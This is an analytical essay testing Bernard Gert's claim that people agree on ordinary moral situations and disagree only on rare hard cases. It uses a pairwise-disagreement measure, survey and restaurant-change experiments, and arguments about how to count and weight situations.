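# Do people agree on ordinary moral situations and differ only on hard cases?

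## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, the philosopher Bernard Gert held that unresolvable disagreement over an issue like abortion can coexist with "total agreement in the overwhelming number of situations in which moral decisions are made". He thought disputed matters look more numerous than they are because they get nearly all the discussion. The opposing view is called descriptive moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines it as the thesis that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements are "much more significant than whatever agreements there may be".

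Both claims are empirical, but even a large survey would not decide between them, because Gert counts situations while the relativist asks how significant the disagreements are. The two could accept the same survey results and keep their positions. Gert (2010) later described the disputed questions, in *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, as "a small but important number", which leaves room for both readings. Anyone who wants a figure for how much people agree, whether to argue about the nature of morality or to decide what an AI system should do on people's behalf, first has to settle what to count and how much each thing counts.

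### Situations and policies

In this report, a situation is any set of circumstances in which someone can act in morally better or worse ways. The word can refer to a type of situation or to a single occurrence, called a token. A waiter giving a customer too much change is a type, and a particular waiter doing so at one table on one evening is a token. Gert's two statements differ on this point. "Situations in which moral decisions are made" seems to refer to tokens, and "moral questions" to types. If a million customers hand back the extra change, that is a million instances of agreement when counting tokens but only one when counting types.

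A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. A person's policy describes what she does, or would do, in all the circumstances she might meet, even though nobody has such a rule in mind. This definition suits Gert's claim because he thinks most moral matters are so uncontroversial that people make no conscious decision about them. A woman who walks past a sleeping stranger without taking his wallet has probably made no decision, but her policy, like everyone else's, still assigns an action to that situation.

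In these terms, the claim is that people's policies nearly coincide over the situations they meet. Testing it requires a weighted list of those situations and a measure of how close the policies are.

Gert often makes the claim about equally informed, impartial and rational persons, but at other times about everyone. Actual people disagree partly because some have the facts wrong or favour themselves, and they may agree only because they share a mistake. A study of actual people therefore tests the claim about everyone directly, but it can test the claim about Gert's idealised persons only with considerable further argument.

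### Pairwise disagreement and its average

Take one situation with a yes/no choice in it, and suppose that a share p of a large population says yes. Draw two people at random. The chance that the first says yes and the second says no is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Pairwise disagreement, the probability that the two choose or judge differently in situation s, is therefore

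d(s) = 2p(1 − p)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 0.5 when the population splits evenly. Although 0.5 looks like a middling value, it is the most disagreement a yes/no question allows. The measure falls slowly at first as the split becomes less even. A 70/30 split still gives 0.42, and the majority must reach about 95% before the measure drops below 0.1.

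When a question has more than two possible answers, the calculation is to square the share of people giving each answer, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. Statisticians call the result the Gini–Simpson index. The US Census Bureau uses it to measure diversity, as the probability that two people drawn at random belong to different groups (Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, 2025). Österreicher and Casquilho note in *On the Gini–Simpson Index and Its Generalisation* that researchers in different fields have invented it several times.

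About 90% of US adults say it is morally wrong for a married person to have an affair, according to the tables in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on the morality of married people having an affair*, which gives a pairwise disagreement of 0.18. On having an abortion, 47% say it is morally wrong and 52% do not, which gives 0.50, the maximum for two answers. But the 52% consists of 21% who call abortion morally acceptable and 31% who say it is not a moral issue. Counting those as separate answers raises the figure to about 0.63, even though the responses are the same.

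The wording of the situation matters as much as the number of answers. In YouGov's *33% of Britons have witnessed shoplifting in the last 12 months*, 17% of respondents thought it potentially acceptable to shoplift from a large company, and 2% thought so of a small one. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents differ is therefore 0.28 for the large company and 0.04 for the small one. A pollster who asked only about "shoplifting" would have got a different number from either.

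To get from single situations to a claim about morality at large one has to average, and an average needs weights. Give each situation a weight w(s), with the weights adding to 1. Average disagreement is then

D = Σ w(s) · d(s)

where the sum runs over every situation on the list. D has a plain reading. It is the probability that two people drawn at random differ in a situation drawn at random, if w(s) is the chance of drawing s. Moral tightness is how low D is over a stated, weighted set of situations: the lower the D, the tighter the morality.

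D always lies between the lowest and highest d(s) on the list. Replacing every d(s) in the sum with the highest one can only raise the total or leave it unchanged, and because the weights add to 1, the new total is the highest d(s). Replacing every d(s) with the lowest shows in the same way that D can't be below the lowest. Someone who is free to choose the weights can give D any value in this range. Putting all the weight on the most disputed situation gives the highest value, and putting it all on the least disputed gives the lowest.

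Suppose the list has two entries, affairs at 0.18 and abortion at 0.50. With equal weights, D is 0.34. If affairs get nine-tenths of the weight, D falls to about 0.21, and if abortion does, D rises to about 0.47. The lower figure could be read as fairly close moral agreement and the higher one as nearly maximal disagreement, even though the respondents and their opinions are the same.

Weights could reflect how often a situation occurs or how much depends on the choice, and either option needs a defence. So does a plain average, because it gives every item the same weight and the result then depends on which items the list's author chose. The surveys reported in Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* covered 15 kinds of behaviour that the pollsters had picked as morally debated. An unweighted D over those 15 would be a valid measure for debated behaviour, but we could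 learn very little from it about Gert's claim, since he holds that debated behaviour is the exception.

### Common or rare, agreed or contested

An ordinary situation is one that occurs often in most people's lives, whether or not people agree about it. The last clause is essential. If "ordinary" already meant "agreed", then the statement that people agree on ordinary situations would be true by definition, and no evidence could bear on it. A contested case, likewise, is a situation on which a substantial share of informed people choose or judge differently, and it may be rare or common. Gert's claim runs the two distinctions together, as if common went with agreed and rare with contested. There are four combinations:

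| | Agreed | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Returning excess change | Eating meat |
| **Rare** | Torture for amusement | Withdrawing life support |

Returning change and withdrawing life support fit the usual picture, in which everyday life is calm and the disputes lie at its edges. Gert himself asks when discontinuing life-preserving treatment counts as killing, and answers that it often turns on a society's conventions, which may be unsettled. (The case is rare in most lives. In an intensive care unit it is part of the job, so "rare" too depends on whose life one has in mind.)

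Gert uses torture for the enjoyment of sadists as an example of a question that obviously has one correct answer. Hardly anyone faces that choice, so including it raises measured agreement if each type of situation counts once, but barely does if situations are weighted by how often they occur. A list with many atrocities that everybody condemns would show very high agreement without measuring whether people agree about situations in their daily lives.

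Eating meat causes more trouble for the claim. Gert lists the treatment of animals among the controversial matters that form only a very small part of moral life, but most people who eat meat face the choice nearly every day. He might reply that hardly anyone makes a moral decision when choosing lunch. But he already counts the many matters on which people make no conscious decision, and he finds most of the agreement there. It is hard to see how he could exclude eating meat and keep the rest.

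A better reply is that whether eating meat is contested depends on the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists it with capital punishment, euthanasia and abortion as a standard example of moral dispute. But Pew Research Center reports that 96% of US adults call eating meat morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Even if everyone else thinks it wrong, the pairwise disagreement is about 0.08, less than half the figure for affairs. Eating meat therefore counts as contested among the philosophers who argue about it, and would in a population that mixed American adults with members of religious communities that forbid meat, but not among American adults alone. Both d(s) and D are defined only for a specified population from which the pairs are drawn.

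### Judgment, action and reasons

Two people can judge a situation the same way, act the same way in it, or have the same reasons. People agree in some of these ways but not others more often than one would expect from the phrase "moral agreement".

Agreement in judgment is agreement about what it would be right or wrong to do. Philosophers dispute what such a judgment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two views of what happens if Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it. On one view they hold incompatible beliefs, as they might about the age of the Earth, and on the other they have clashing attitudes. Pairwise disagreement is compatible with both views because it requires only that Jane and Eric give different answers to the same question.

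What people do can differ widely from what they say they do, as studies of excess change show. In Rasmussen Reports' *31% Have Had a Lost Wallet Returned to Them*, a telephone survey of American adults, 87% said that they give back the extra money when given too much change. *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013) describes an experiment in which diners who paid in cash at an Israeli restaurant received 10 or 40 shekels too much, about $3 or $12, and 128 of 192 kept it. In *A field experiment on dishonesty*, Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021) repeated the test with smaller sums in two Czech restaurants, where 153 of 219 customers gave the money back.

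The pairwise figure d(s) is about 0.44 for the Israeli diners and 0.42 for the Czech ones. Most of the Israeli diners kept the money and most of the Czech diners returned it, but the figures are similar because d(s) measures how divided a group is, regardless of which side has the majority. If one diner is drawn from each study, the chance that the two acted differently is about 0.57. The ceiling of 0.5 applies only to pairs drawn from a single population, which matters if the relativist's claim is about differences between societies.

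Comparing the poll with the experiments requires some caution, because they come from three different countries and some diners may not have noticed the extra money. Procházka and colleagues excluded only the two customers who never looked at their change. They also found that 80% returned the larger sum and 62% the smaller, and that every repeat customer who received the larger sum gave it back, so "returning excess change" covers several situations with different amounts of disagreement. Still, the example counts as agreed going by what people say, although their behavior, at least in these restaurants, would make it contested.

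Gert could accept this. In his account, a person who breaks a moral rule but would not want everyone to know that such violations are allowed is making a special exception for himself. A diner who pockets the change and would condemn another diner for doing so has behaved badly, but he agrees with everyone else in judgment. Widespread bad behaviour is therefore compatible with the claim about judgments, but not with the claim that people's policies nearly coincide, if a policy describes what people actually do. People can also act alike while judging differently. Jane and Eric may both order the lentils, Jane because she thinks it wrong to kill animals and Eric because lentils are cheaper.

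The claim was never meant to cover people's reasons. Gert concedes at the outset that people agree even less on whether any account of morality is adequate than they do on moral matters. Utilitarians judge an act by how much good it does for everyone affected, while Kantians ask whether one could will its principle as a universal law. They differ about what makes any act right, including acts they both approve, such as handing back the change. Since a policy lists actions and leaves out the grounds for them, D can be low even when people disagree completely about the grounds.

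People can also agree on a general rule but disagree about a particular case. Gert writes that everyone agrees that killing, deceiving and breaking promises need a justification, but that people differ over what counts as an adequate one. A survey that asks whether deception is wrong will find near-unanimity but reveal little about policies, because a policy has to assign an action to each occasion. People may even disagree on whether any deception has taken place. Gert's example is someone saying "So pleased to see you" to a person they are not pleased to see.

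## The argument that moral agreement is vast but goes unnoticed

Gert's case is short, and he never lays it out in steps. Put together from his two papers, it goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone agrees that killing, causing pain, deceiving, cheating and a few other kinds of action are wrong unless there is an adequate justification for them.
2. Most moral matters are so clear that people never consciously decide them.
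3. People discuss controversial matters much more than uncontroversial ones.
4. People judge how common disagreement is by how much of it they hear.

Therefore people overestimate moral disagreement, and agreement is in fact overwhelming.

Gert's argument needs the fourth premise, though he doesn't state it. Premises 3 and 4 explain why people would overestimate disagreement, but they would explain it just as well if the true amount of disagreement were moderate. The other half of the conclusion, that agreement is overwhelming, therefore has to come from premises 1 and 2.

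### What "needs a justification" leaves open

The first premise draws on Gert's longer account of morality. He thinks that all thoughtful people use the same moral system, mostly without being able to state it, much as they speak grammatically without being able to recite the grammar. The system has ten rules. Five forbid causing what he thinks every rational person wants to avoid: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. The other five require people not to deceive or cheat, and to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty, by which he mainly means the duties of a job or social role. The system also includes ideals, such as relieving pain, which it encourages but does not require. Someone who wants to break a rule must describe the violation by its morally relevant features, and then ask whether they would favour everyone knowing that violations of that kind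 are allowed.

Gert concedes that people differ over what counts as an adequate justification. These disagreements could be frequent. One man might think that sparing a friend embarrassment justifies a lie, while another thinks that only saving a life does. Both accept the rule against deception, but they could disagree about white lies several times a week. Premise 1 would still be true even if people split evenly over every lie anyone was tempted to tell.

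Gert can point to agreement on some justifications as well as on the bare rules. Everyone, he writes, accepts breaking a trivial promise to help an injured person, and no one hesitates to condemn a person who harms others simply because he does not like them. He adds that everyone accepts a demand for impartiality, so that whatever justifies a violation for one person must justify it for anyone else in the same situation. This demand does little to make people's policies agree, since each of the two men above can apply his own standard to everybody consistently. The clear cases do support Gert, but they lie at the two ends of the range, and the dispute is about how much of moral life lies in between.

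Gert also compares morality to a card game or backyard basketball, which have rules but no referee. He argues that such a game can't even start unless the players agree about almost everything. This is a good reason to expect people who live together to share some rules, but a weaker reason to expect them to agree on nearly every occasion. Players who accept the same rules can disagree about a fair number of fouls and still finish the game.

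### Matters that nobody consciously decides

The evidence for premise 2 is Gert's observation that people condemn unjustified deception, cheating and promise-breaking without hesitation. The word "unjustified" explains some of this, for the same reason as before. But a lack of hesitation shows only how sure each person is, and two people can be equally sure of opposite answers. Of the restaurant customers who received too much change, some probably kept it and others probably returned it, both without much thought. To show that people agree, one would have to check that their unhesitating answers are the same.

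Premise 2 is also unclear about what it counts. Gert notes that he can obey the moral rules while he is asleep, and toward people he knows nothing about, because each rule can be stated as a prohibition. That is true, but it can make agreement very easy to find. If every moment in which one person does not kill another counts as a matter on which people agree, then agreement is almost total before anyone has answered a question, and no dispute about abortion or the treatment of animals could noticeably reduce it. If we count only the occasions when someone has some reason or temptation to break a rule, there are far fewer of them, and disputes make up a larger share. Gert does not choose between these ways of counting.

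Gert also restricts the count by excluding some disputes from morality. In his 2010 paper, he says that people who regard contraception or homosexual behaviour as moral matters are mistaken. Neither breaks any of the ten rules, so he classes them as personal or religious matters. He does this on principle, because he thinks that objections based on beliefs that only some rational people hold, such as religious beliefs, cannot settle what morality forbids to everyone. Yet contraception is a regular concern in many people's lives, and those who think it wrong do not take themselves to be expressing a preference. Leaving it out raises the measured level of agreement, just as deleting the divisive items from a questionnaire would. That may be acceptable in a theory of what impartial and rational persons would say, but in a claim about what actual people think, it removes some of the disagreement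 by definition.

Gert also sets aside disagreements about facts because they raise no philosophical problem, though he writes that they are by far the most common source of moral disagreement. He mentions hospital ethics committees, whose members differ mainly because they expect different things to happen to the patient. But two doctors who disagree about whether to continue a treatment because they disagree about the prognosis still choose differently, so they add to pairwise disagreement. By Gert's own account, then, actual people disagree much more than the handful of controversies that philosophers discuss would suggest.

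### From what people discuss to what they believe

Premises 3 and 4 are plausible as claims about psychology. Newspapers, for example, don't report on the millions of people who didn't rob anyone. A small calculation can show what these premises imply about the true level of disagreement.

Let c be the share of moral situations that are contested, and suppose that people discuss a contested situation k times as often as an agreed one. For every 100 situations there are 100c contested ones, each with k units of discussion, and 100(1 − c) agreed ones with one unit each. The share of all moral discussion that concerns contested situations is therefore

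q = kc / (kc + 1 − c)

If 2% of situations are contested and people discuss them 50 times as often as the rest, about half of all moral discussion concerns disputes. The result is also about half if 17% of situations are contested and people discuss them only five times as often, so the share of discussion that concerns disputes doesn't show how many situations are contested. Gert is right that discussion makes disagreement look more common than it is, as long as people discuss contested situations more often than others, unless all situations are contested or none are. The size of this error depends on how over-represented disputes are in what people see, and Gert offers no evidence on that.

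The calculation also depends on people knowing which situations are contested, and sometimes they don't. Hardly anyone argues about whether to return excess change, yet most of the Israeli diners kept it. People may also avoid a subject because they suspect they would quarrel over it. Silence is therefore weak evidence of agreement, and discussion could give too favorable an impression of how people actually behave.

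### Davidson on the agreement that disagreement requires

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) gave a reason to expect wide agreement even without observing it. Suppose we know only which sentences a speaker holds to be true. Whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what he means by it and what he believes, and we can't work out either without the other. To begin understanding him, we have to assume that he mostly believes what we would believe in his place, and assign meanings to his words on that basis.

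Davidson imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He might have mistaken one boat for the other. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We can consider either explanation only because we already assume that he sees a boat, knows what boats are and is talking about this one. Without any of these shared beliefs, we would have no reason to think he was wrong about boats rather than right about something else. Davidson concludes that to understand other people at all, we must "count them right in most matters".

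In later essays in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) extended the argument to values. We learn what people mean by "good" or "wrong" by noticing what they apply the words to, as we do with "rain". If a stranger used a word we had translated as "wrong" very differently from how we use "wrong", we could always decide that we had mistranslated it. He therefore thinks that people agree more on moral and other values than they first seem to. This is close to Gert's conclusion, but Davidson reaches it by considering what understanding speech requires.

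If the argument works, it rules out the most extreme form of relativism, on which two societies could share no values and each know this about the other. But it establishes less than Gert needs. The 1974 paper comes closest to specifying how much agreement is needed with the phrase "most matters", but elsewhere it requires only "some foundation" in agreement, and there is no settled way to count beliefs. The paper is also about belief in general, so the shared background includes beliefs about things like the weather and furniture. Two people could share all of those beliefs and still disagree about a large part of morality. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate, for example, understand each other's sentences despite their disagreement. Two people would need to agree on enough applications of "wrong" for the word to mean the same thing to both of them, but perhaps a few dozen clear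 cases of cruelty and treachery would be enough.

Davidson himself says that the presumption of similar values is a condition of correct interpretation, not an empirical claim. An interpreter may have to choose translations that make the speaker largely agree with her, but then she can't use the resulting agreement to measure how similar their values are.

The argument also has limited application to morality. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer grants its premises for the sake of argument and concludes that they support convergence only on a limited range of comparatively basic values, roughly those without which we could not make sense of someone as acting for reasons at all. He also reports that Davidson expected less convergence on fairness, justice and social welfare, which are further from these basic values. Much of what people call moral disagreement concerns those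 subjects.

### Agreeing on the case and differing on the reason

One objection to Gert is that people who hold different moral theories are bound to reach different verdicts. The best-known reply is in Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and it draws on their own experience. In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission to advise on the ethics of research on human subjects. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Toulmin was a consultant to it. The members came from different professions and held different religious and philosophical views. According to Jonsen and Toulmin, they usually agreed on what to recommend about particular kinds of research but disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin inferred that people's moral certainty lies mainly in their judgments about cases, and that principles come later and are less secure.

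The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People can agree that the law should protect endangered species, for instance, even if one cares about the animals themselves and another about future medicines. Sunstein thought courts rely on such agreements because judges who would never settle their deeper differences still have to decide the case. He also recognised the opposite pattern, in which people endorse an abstract principle such as freedom of speech but disagree about what it requires.

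Both accounts show that people can agree on verdicts while disagreeing on theory, but not how often they do. The commission's members were specially selected, heard the same evidence, discussed it together over several years, and had the task of producing recommendations. A member might sign a recommendation he thought second best because the alternative was no recommendation at all. So the agreement Jonsen and Toulmin describe could have been partly a compromise, and it came after far more deliberation than anyone gives to an ordinary moral decision. In Gert's favour, research on prisoners or children is a hard subject, and people who can agree about it might be expected to agree about simpler things. But the members' agreement after years of discussion is poor evidence of what eleven strangers would have said before any discussion. Agreement between courts is also hard to interpret, because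 they often choose between only two outcomes, and two judges who each tossed a coin would agree half the time.

Davidson says that disagreement about general principles is usually harder to make intelligible than disagreement about the value of particular acts. This suggests that people would share principles and disagree about cases, which seems to contradict the commission's experience. The conflict is smaller than it looks because "principle" can mean either a broad consideration, such as that suffering counts against an action, or a theory of why such considerations matter and which takes priority when they conflict. The commission later published the Belmont Report, which rests on the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Its members could evidently agree on broad considerations, and on many recommendations, while holding different theories. Gert's first premise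 is about agreement on broad considerations, but his conclusion is about verdicts. A person could consistently accept the premise and reject the conclusion, so agreement on verdicts needs separate evidence.

### Objections to the ten rules

In *Comments on Gert*, published alongside Gert's paper, Keulartz doubts that everyone agrees about the nature of morality, and doubts even more that everyone thinks its goal is to reduce harm. He thinks Gert's ten rules leave out justice, fairness and respect for autonomy. His main example is discrimination in hiring. Gert treats it as depriving someone of freedom, but does not normally count it as a deprivation when a better-qualified candidate gets the job. Keulartz replies that this distinction already assumes that fairness requires employers to consider every qualified candidate equally and look only at relevant qualities. He also argues that an account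 based on harm cannot distinguish discrimination against a minority from preferential hiring in its favour, because the rejected candidates suffer the same harm in both cases. Yet nearly everybody condemns the first, while opinion is divided on the second. Similarly, losing to a cheat need not hurt more than losing to a stronger player or to bad luck, so the wrong of cheating seems to lie in its unfairness.

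Gert has answers to some of this. He justifies one group of rules, including the rule against cheating, by the harm that results when people generally break them, so a single act of cheating need not do any extra damage. On hiring, his test is what would happen if everyone knew that a kind of violation was allowed. Publicly allowing employers to shut out a minority could have much worse effects than publicly allowing them to favour it for a time, even if each rejected candidate is equally disappointed. People will estimate the effects of preferential hiring differently, which would explain why they disagree about it.

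Gert could also point out that Keulartz is mostly attacking his description of morality. The objection about hiring depends on near-universal condemnation of discrimination, which is some of the agreement Gert is talking about. But the description matters to the argument because nobody can check every situation, and Gert says that agreement on cases is based on agreement about what morality is and what it is for. If people do not agree about that, he has less reason to expect the agreement found in clear examples to extend to the rest. And if fairness belongs to morality in its own right, there are many more moral situations to count, including those about pay, taxes and who gets what. Keulartz complains that the harm-based account makes redistribution an act of generosity that nobody can expect of anyone. Gert could say that paying one's taxes falls under the rule to obey the law, and that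 how high taxes should be is a matter for politics. But people who leave that decision to politics still disagree about what is fair.

A related difficulty concerns helping others. In *Common Morality*, a review of the book in which Gert developed his account, Stratton-Lake (2005) finds the theory "generally very plausible" and does not dispute the claim about agreement, but he questions the line between rules and ideals. Most people feel that someone who could help another with little or no sacrifice, and doesn't, has failed to do something morality requires. In Gert's system, that person has only fallen short of an ideal. Stratton-Lake thinks the view of W. D. Ross, who counted helping others among our moral duties, fits this intuition better, although Gert's account better fits the many cases in which helping is admirable but optional.

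Gert gives a partial reply in a footnote, where he allows that special circumstances can create duties, such as being in a unique position to save someone from serious harm without significant sacrifice. This covers a passer-by who alone sees a child fall into a pond, but not the far more common situations in which many people could help, such as when two hundred people walk past a beggar in an hour or a charity appeal reaches a million homes. Thoughtful people differ on whether giving in these situations is required or merely kind. They may still agree that giving is better than not giving, so whether such situations count as agreed depends on whether one asks what is required or what is better.

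Gert's claim is plausible as a claim about proportion. People do share many verdicts that they never discuss, and neither Keulartz nor Stratton-Lake denies this. But a proportion depends on the total, and each part of the argument allows more than one total. One can count the sleeper's obedience to the rules or only moments of temptation, and can include contraception or leave it out. Gert remarks that nobody on either side of the abortion debate thinks women should get pregnant in order to have abortions, and that everyone would welcome fewer abortions if this did not reduce pregnant women's freedom. Abortion could therefore count as one dispute, or as one dispute and two agreements.

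## What counts as one moral situation

Abortion can be counted as one dispute, or as one dispute and two agreements, and every other entry on a list of moral situations raises the same question of how to count. Finding a lost wallet could be a single type of situation, or it could be divided by whether the finder is a child, a pensioner or a police officer, whether the wallet holds nothing or a month's wages, and whether the owner is a neighbour or a tourist. If we distinguish ten kinds of finder, ten sums and ten kinds of owner, there are a thousand types.

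Suppose pairwise disagreement is 0.05 for every version of returning the wallet and 0.50 for abortion. If each counts as one situation, half of the situations are contested and average disagreement, D, is about 0.28. If the wallet counts as a thousand situations and abortion as one, only one situation in 1,001 is contested and D is about 0.05. Someone could get the opposite result by counting the wallet once and dividing abortion into a thousand situations, one for each combination of forty weeks of pregnancy and twenty-five possible reasons. If people are as divided over each of these as over the original question, D is about 0.50. People's opinions are the same under all three counts, so the statement that people agree in nearly all situations is neither true nor false until someone specifies what counts as one situation.

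Dividing a question can also change the answers. An abortion in the sixth week to save the woman's life is unlikely to split people in the same way as one in the thirty-sixth week for a minor reason. Suppose there are just two kinds of abortion, with equal weight, and that 20% of people condemn the first and 80% the second. Pairwise disagreement is 0.32 for each. A pollster who asked only about "abortion" might find people evenly split and get 0.50. As long as the share saying yes to the broad question is the average of the shares for the narrow ones, dividing it can only lower average disagreement or leave it unchanged. (The graph of 2p(1 − p) is an arch, and an average of points on an arch can't lie above it.)

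Dividing a situation into narrower ones may reduce disagreement only slightly. Pairwise disagreement among the Czech diners who received too much change was 0.42 overall, and it averages about 0.40 when we separate the larger sum from the smaller. The condition about averages can also fail, because someone answering a broad question may think of one striking case, or of no case at all.

### Putting every possible question on the list

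Including every possible question doesn't remove the need to choose a list. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* discusses a theorem that shows why. Satosi Watanabe, who proved it, named it after Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Four hypothetical people have moral codes that differ on two ordinary questions, whether one may eat meat and whether one may tell white lies. The last column of the table shows whether each code treats the two alike, which is a stranger question.

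| | Permits eating meat | Permits white lies | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | No |
| **Dev** | No | No | Yes |

On the two ordinary questions, Anna agrees once with Ben, once with Carla and never with Dev. But there are many other yes/no questions about these four codes. For this comparison, two questions count as one if they divide the codes into the same yes and no groups. Each code can go into either group, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different questions.

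Anna and Dev agree on a question if both are in the yes group or both are in the no group. In each case there are four ways to place Ben and Carla, so Anna and Dev agree on 4 + 4 = 8 questions and differ on the other 8. The same calculation works for any two people, so every pair agrees on exactly 8 of the 16. With n different codes there are 2ⁿ questions, and any two codes agree on half of them.

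Blumson counts slightly differently, ignoring properties that both things lack. Anna's and Dev's codes have four properties in common, and each has four that the other lacks, so they share four of twelve, or a third. This proportion is also the same for every pair.

Restricting the list to simple questions doesn't help unless we can say what makes a question simple. Suppose a community has a single word for treating white lies and eating meat alike, and regards this and eating meat as the basic questions. Its members could work out a code's position on white lies from the other two answers. On their basic questions, Anna agrees once with Dev and never with Carla, whereas on ours it was the other way round. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, classed his duckling example with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before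 a certain date and blue otherwise. In both examples, which things count as alike depends on which words we begin with.

Blumson considers two main solutions: recognising fewer properties or giving them different weights. He finds that recognising fewer properties often fails. If we keep every property that something actually has, the proportion in common is still a third. If we keep only the most specific properties, no two different things share any. For moral codes, this would mean asking only "Is this exactly Anna's code?", "Is this exactly Ben's code?" and so on, so two people who differed at all would count as disagreeing completely. Blumson therefore prefers weights. A short list of questions is a special case of weighting, where the chosen questions have a weight of 1 and all others have 0. He leaves open whether the weights reflect how important the properties are to us, as Goodman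 thought, or how natural they are in themselves, as David Lewis did.

The theorem doesn't refute Gert. "Does this code treat meat and white lies alike?" is a question about a code, and nobody ever faces a situation where they have to act on it. The situations people do face depend on what they need, what they own and what they can do to each other, and they are a small selection from the logically possible questions. People might agree in 99% of them, but that figure would depend on the selection, which logic alone doesn't determine.

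### Principles and their applications

Even a real moral matter can be described broadly or narrowly. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, examined how much this matters while testing a view then common among political theorists, that a democracy needs near-unanimity on its basic principles. They randomly sampled 1% of the registered voters in each of two university towns, Ann Arbor in Michigan and Tallahassee in Florida. Interviewers read out five general statements. One was that democracy is the best form of government. Two were about majority rule, including the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and two were about the freedom of minorities to criticise decisions and to seek support. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each statement.

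The interviewers also read out ten statements that applied these principles to particular cases, such as whether a Communist should be free to make a speech favouring Communism or to run for mayor. Others were about a speech against churches and religion, a Black mayor taking office, and letting only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects. Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of the ten in either town, and on six it was between 25% and 75% in both. More educated voters gave answers closer to the principles, but even they reached 90% agreement on only three statements in Ann Arbor and none in Tallahassee. In the referendum case, about 76% of the highly educated in Ann Arbor and 82% in Tallahassee gave the answer that conflicted with the principle of an equal say.

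Pairwise disagreement was therefore between 0.04 and 0.10 for the principles. For the applications, the percentages imply an unweighted average of at least 0.29. The same voters answered both sets, and the ten applications concern the same subjects as the five principles. A researcher could have reported either a high level of agreement or a good deal of conflict, depending on whether they listed only the principles or only the applications.

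Prothro and Grigg did not choose their applications at random, however. Several of the statements concerned groups that were unpopular at the time, where one would expect support for a principle to give way. Free speech also protects a speech about road repairs, and presumably almost everyone in both towns would have let someone give one. The survey shows that people can share a principle and disagree about some of its applications, but not what proportion.

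The voters also may not have contradicted themselves. Prothro and Grigg treat the principle of an equal say as having no exceptions, and note that restricting the vote to taxpayers is inconsistent with the "unqualified" principle. But some voters may have assumed exceptions when they agreed to it. They would then have agreed only in the way that people agree on Gert's rules.

In Tallahassee, 42.0% of the voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, a pairwise disagreement of 0.49. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to obstruct the campaign. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them. If we go by behaviour, the white residents agreed almost completely about whether to obstruct the candidate.

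### Counting what people do not do

Cases of doing nothing raise the earlier problem that agreement is almost total if every moment of not harming someone counts. The exact percentage depends on the unit of time. Suppose a woman is awake for sixteen hours, makes twenty choices that other people would dispute and otherwise keeps Gert's ten rules. If we count one agreed situation per rule per hour, there are 160 of them, and the disputed choices are 11% of the total. If we count the same day by the minute, they are about 0.2%, and if we count it by the second, about 0.003%. These figures cover only her conduct toward one other person. Gert's rules apply toward everyone at once, so we could multiply the agreed situations by several billion.

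Some of Gert's unconscious decisions may belong to this trivial kind, and others may not. A shop assistant who gives correct change to a customer who isn't counting could have cheated him and gained by it, even if she never thought of it. A commuter who doesn't strangle the man in the next seat also had an opportunity, but no reason to take it. That people behave like the shop assistant is a real finding about their morality, but it would be odd to say the same of the commuter, who would refrain even if he had no morality at all.

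Gert's examples of what people condemn without hesitation include cheating and breaking promises. These often bring some advantage, so he may have people like the shop assistant in mind. His remark that he can obey the rules in his sleep is meant to explain why society may punish people for breaking rules but not for failing to pursue ideals, not to count agreements. Still, he gives no way to distinguish the shop assistant from the commuter.

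A reasonable rule is to count an omission only when the person could have acted otherwise and had something to gain by doing so. Walking past an unattended laptop in a café without taking it would count, although hardly anyone takes it. It would be a mistake to count only omissions where a noticeable share of people do act otherwise, because that would exclude unanimous situations by definition. This would favour the relativist, just as leaving out contraception favours Gert.

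Counting every moment wouldn't necessarily help Gert anyway. Some people believe anyone living in comfort is obliged to give to those in desperate need. They could say each second spent not giving is also a moral situation, and a contested one. If we count ten rules kept and one disputed omission for every second, one situation in eleven is contested, and the share is the same if we count by the minute or hour. Gert would answer that helping is an ideal and not a requirement, but that is part of what people disagree about.

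### The same problem in the theory of knowledge

Philosophers of knowledge have struggled with a similar question. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks through her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief that a maple is there seems justified. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no rate of success. Only a type of process can have one, and hers belongs to endlessly many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising maples by their typical appearance is more so. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith did that too, because the window pane is a solid obstruction, though a transparent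 one. The generality problem is to say which type determines whether her belief is justified.

Each moral situation happens only once. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and decides what to do with it. To ask whether other people would do the same, we have to say what counts as being in the same situation.

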